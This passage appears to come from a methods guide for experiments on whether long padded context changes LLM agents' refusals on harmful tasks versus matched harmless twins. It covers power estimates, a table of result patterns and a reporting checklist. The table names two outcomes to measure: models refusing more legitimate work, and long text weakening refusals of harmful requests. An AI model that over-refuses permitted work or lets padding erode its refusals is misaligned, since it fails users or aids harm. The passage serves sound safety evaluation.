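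The cloud descriptions raised violations by 12.7 points for Gemini and 7.3 for Llama, with about 180 runs per condition. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard errors are about 5 and 4 points, so Llama's total effect isn't significant. The length effect implied for Gemini is about 5 points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −5 to +15, so the data are compatible with no length effect or with one as large as the total effect. All the runs also followed one scripted conversation, and the neutral descriptions were on average 138 tokens longer than the cloud ones.

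### What to cut

A full grid of four paddings, two placements and three lengths has 24 long conditions for each model. Running the grid takes a lot of compute because an agent usually has to process the padding again at every step. With five steps per task, one long condition with 316 pairs and two runs uses about 632 million input tokens per model.

The intermediate lengths should be cut first, because they don't help to identify the cause. Multi-task padding should also be cut, since it tests the separate effect of competing requests. The placement and relevance conditions can be cut next if the claim doesn't need them. Cutting the random words and the repeated sentence would limit the claim to encyclopedia text.

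A team with only 44 task pairs should keep the short neutral and long neutral conditions and run each task ten times. Under the same assumptions, it could detect a change of about 10 points in refusals and an interaction of about 14 points. It shouldn't break the result down by harm category.

### What each pattern of results would support

Each row compares long neutral text with short neutral text unless it lists another condition. "No change" means the confidence interval lies inside a margin chosen in advance.

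| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Refusals rise on harmful tasks, with no change in refusals or completion on harmless twins | The long text makes the model refuse harmful tasks more often |
| Refusals rise equally on both, and both kinds of refusal cite harm | The model has become more cautious in general and now refuses more legitimate work |
| "Inability" and "off task" rise on both | The model is losing track of its tasks, and this isn't evidence of greater caution |
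| Refusals and harmful completions move in opposite directions, with refusals falling, and harmless completion doesn't change | The long text weakens the model's refusals |
| Refusals fall, but completion falls on both harmful and harmless tasks | The model has lost ability, and its willingness to do harm is unclear |
| Blocked requests account for the change | The provider's filter responds to the long text, and the model's own response is unknown |
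| The change occurs with only one filler | The filler matters, and a claim about length isn't justified |
| The change is larger with related text than with long neutral text | The subject matters, because source, style, length and placement are similar |
| The change is larger with text after the task | Placement matters, possibly through distance from the task to the answer |
| Models change in opposite directions | There is no single answer for language models, so each needs its own result |
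| No change in refusals | Any average effect of this text at this length is smaller than the margin |
| The interval includes both zero and effects larger than the margin | The experiment is inconclusive |

### A reporting checklist

General guidance doesn't yet cover this kind of experiment well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft in early 2026, and a July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement, leaves out refusal testing and evaluations of agents. A report on context and refusals should include:

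- The main contrast in one sentence, with the date of the registered plan and any departures from it.
- The exact model versions, providers, settings and dates of testing.
- The number of unique tasks, their sources and the number of runs per task.
- Examples of harmless twins and the method for matching their difficulty, with harmful details left out where publication could cause harm.
- The source of each padding, the number of different passages and the length in each model's own tokens.
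- The distance from the start of the prompt to the task and from the task to the answer.
- The method for randomizing the order of runs and assigning passages to tasks.
- Counts of all seven outcomes in every condition, for harmful and harmless tasks separately.
- Tool calls made before and after any refusal.
- The judge's version and instructions, with its error rate in each condition and for each model.
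- The number of runs without a label, and worst-case bounds on the refusal rate.
- The effect for each model with a confidence interval that treats tasks, not runs, as the independent units.
- The power calculation, with the assumed variances and the smallest effect worth detecting.
- Every test in each family, the correction used and all unplanned analyses.
- Prompts, padding and logs, or a reason for withholding them.
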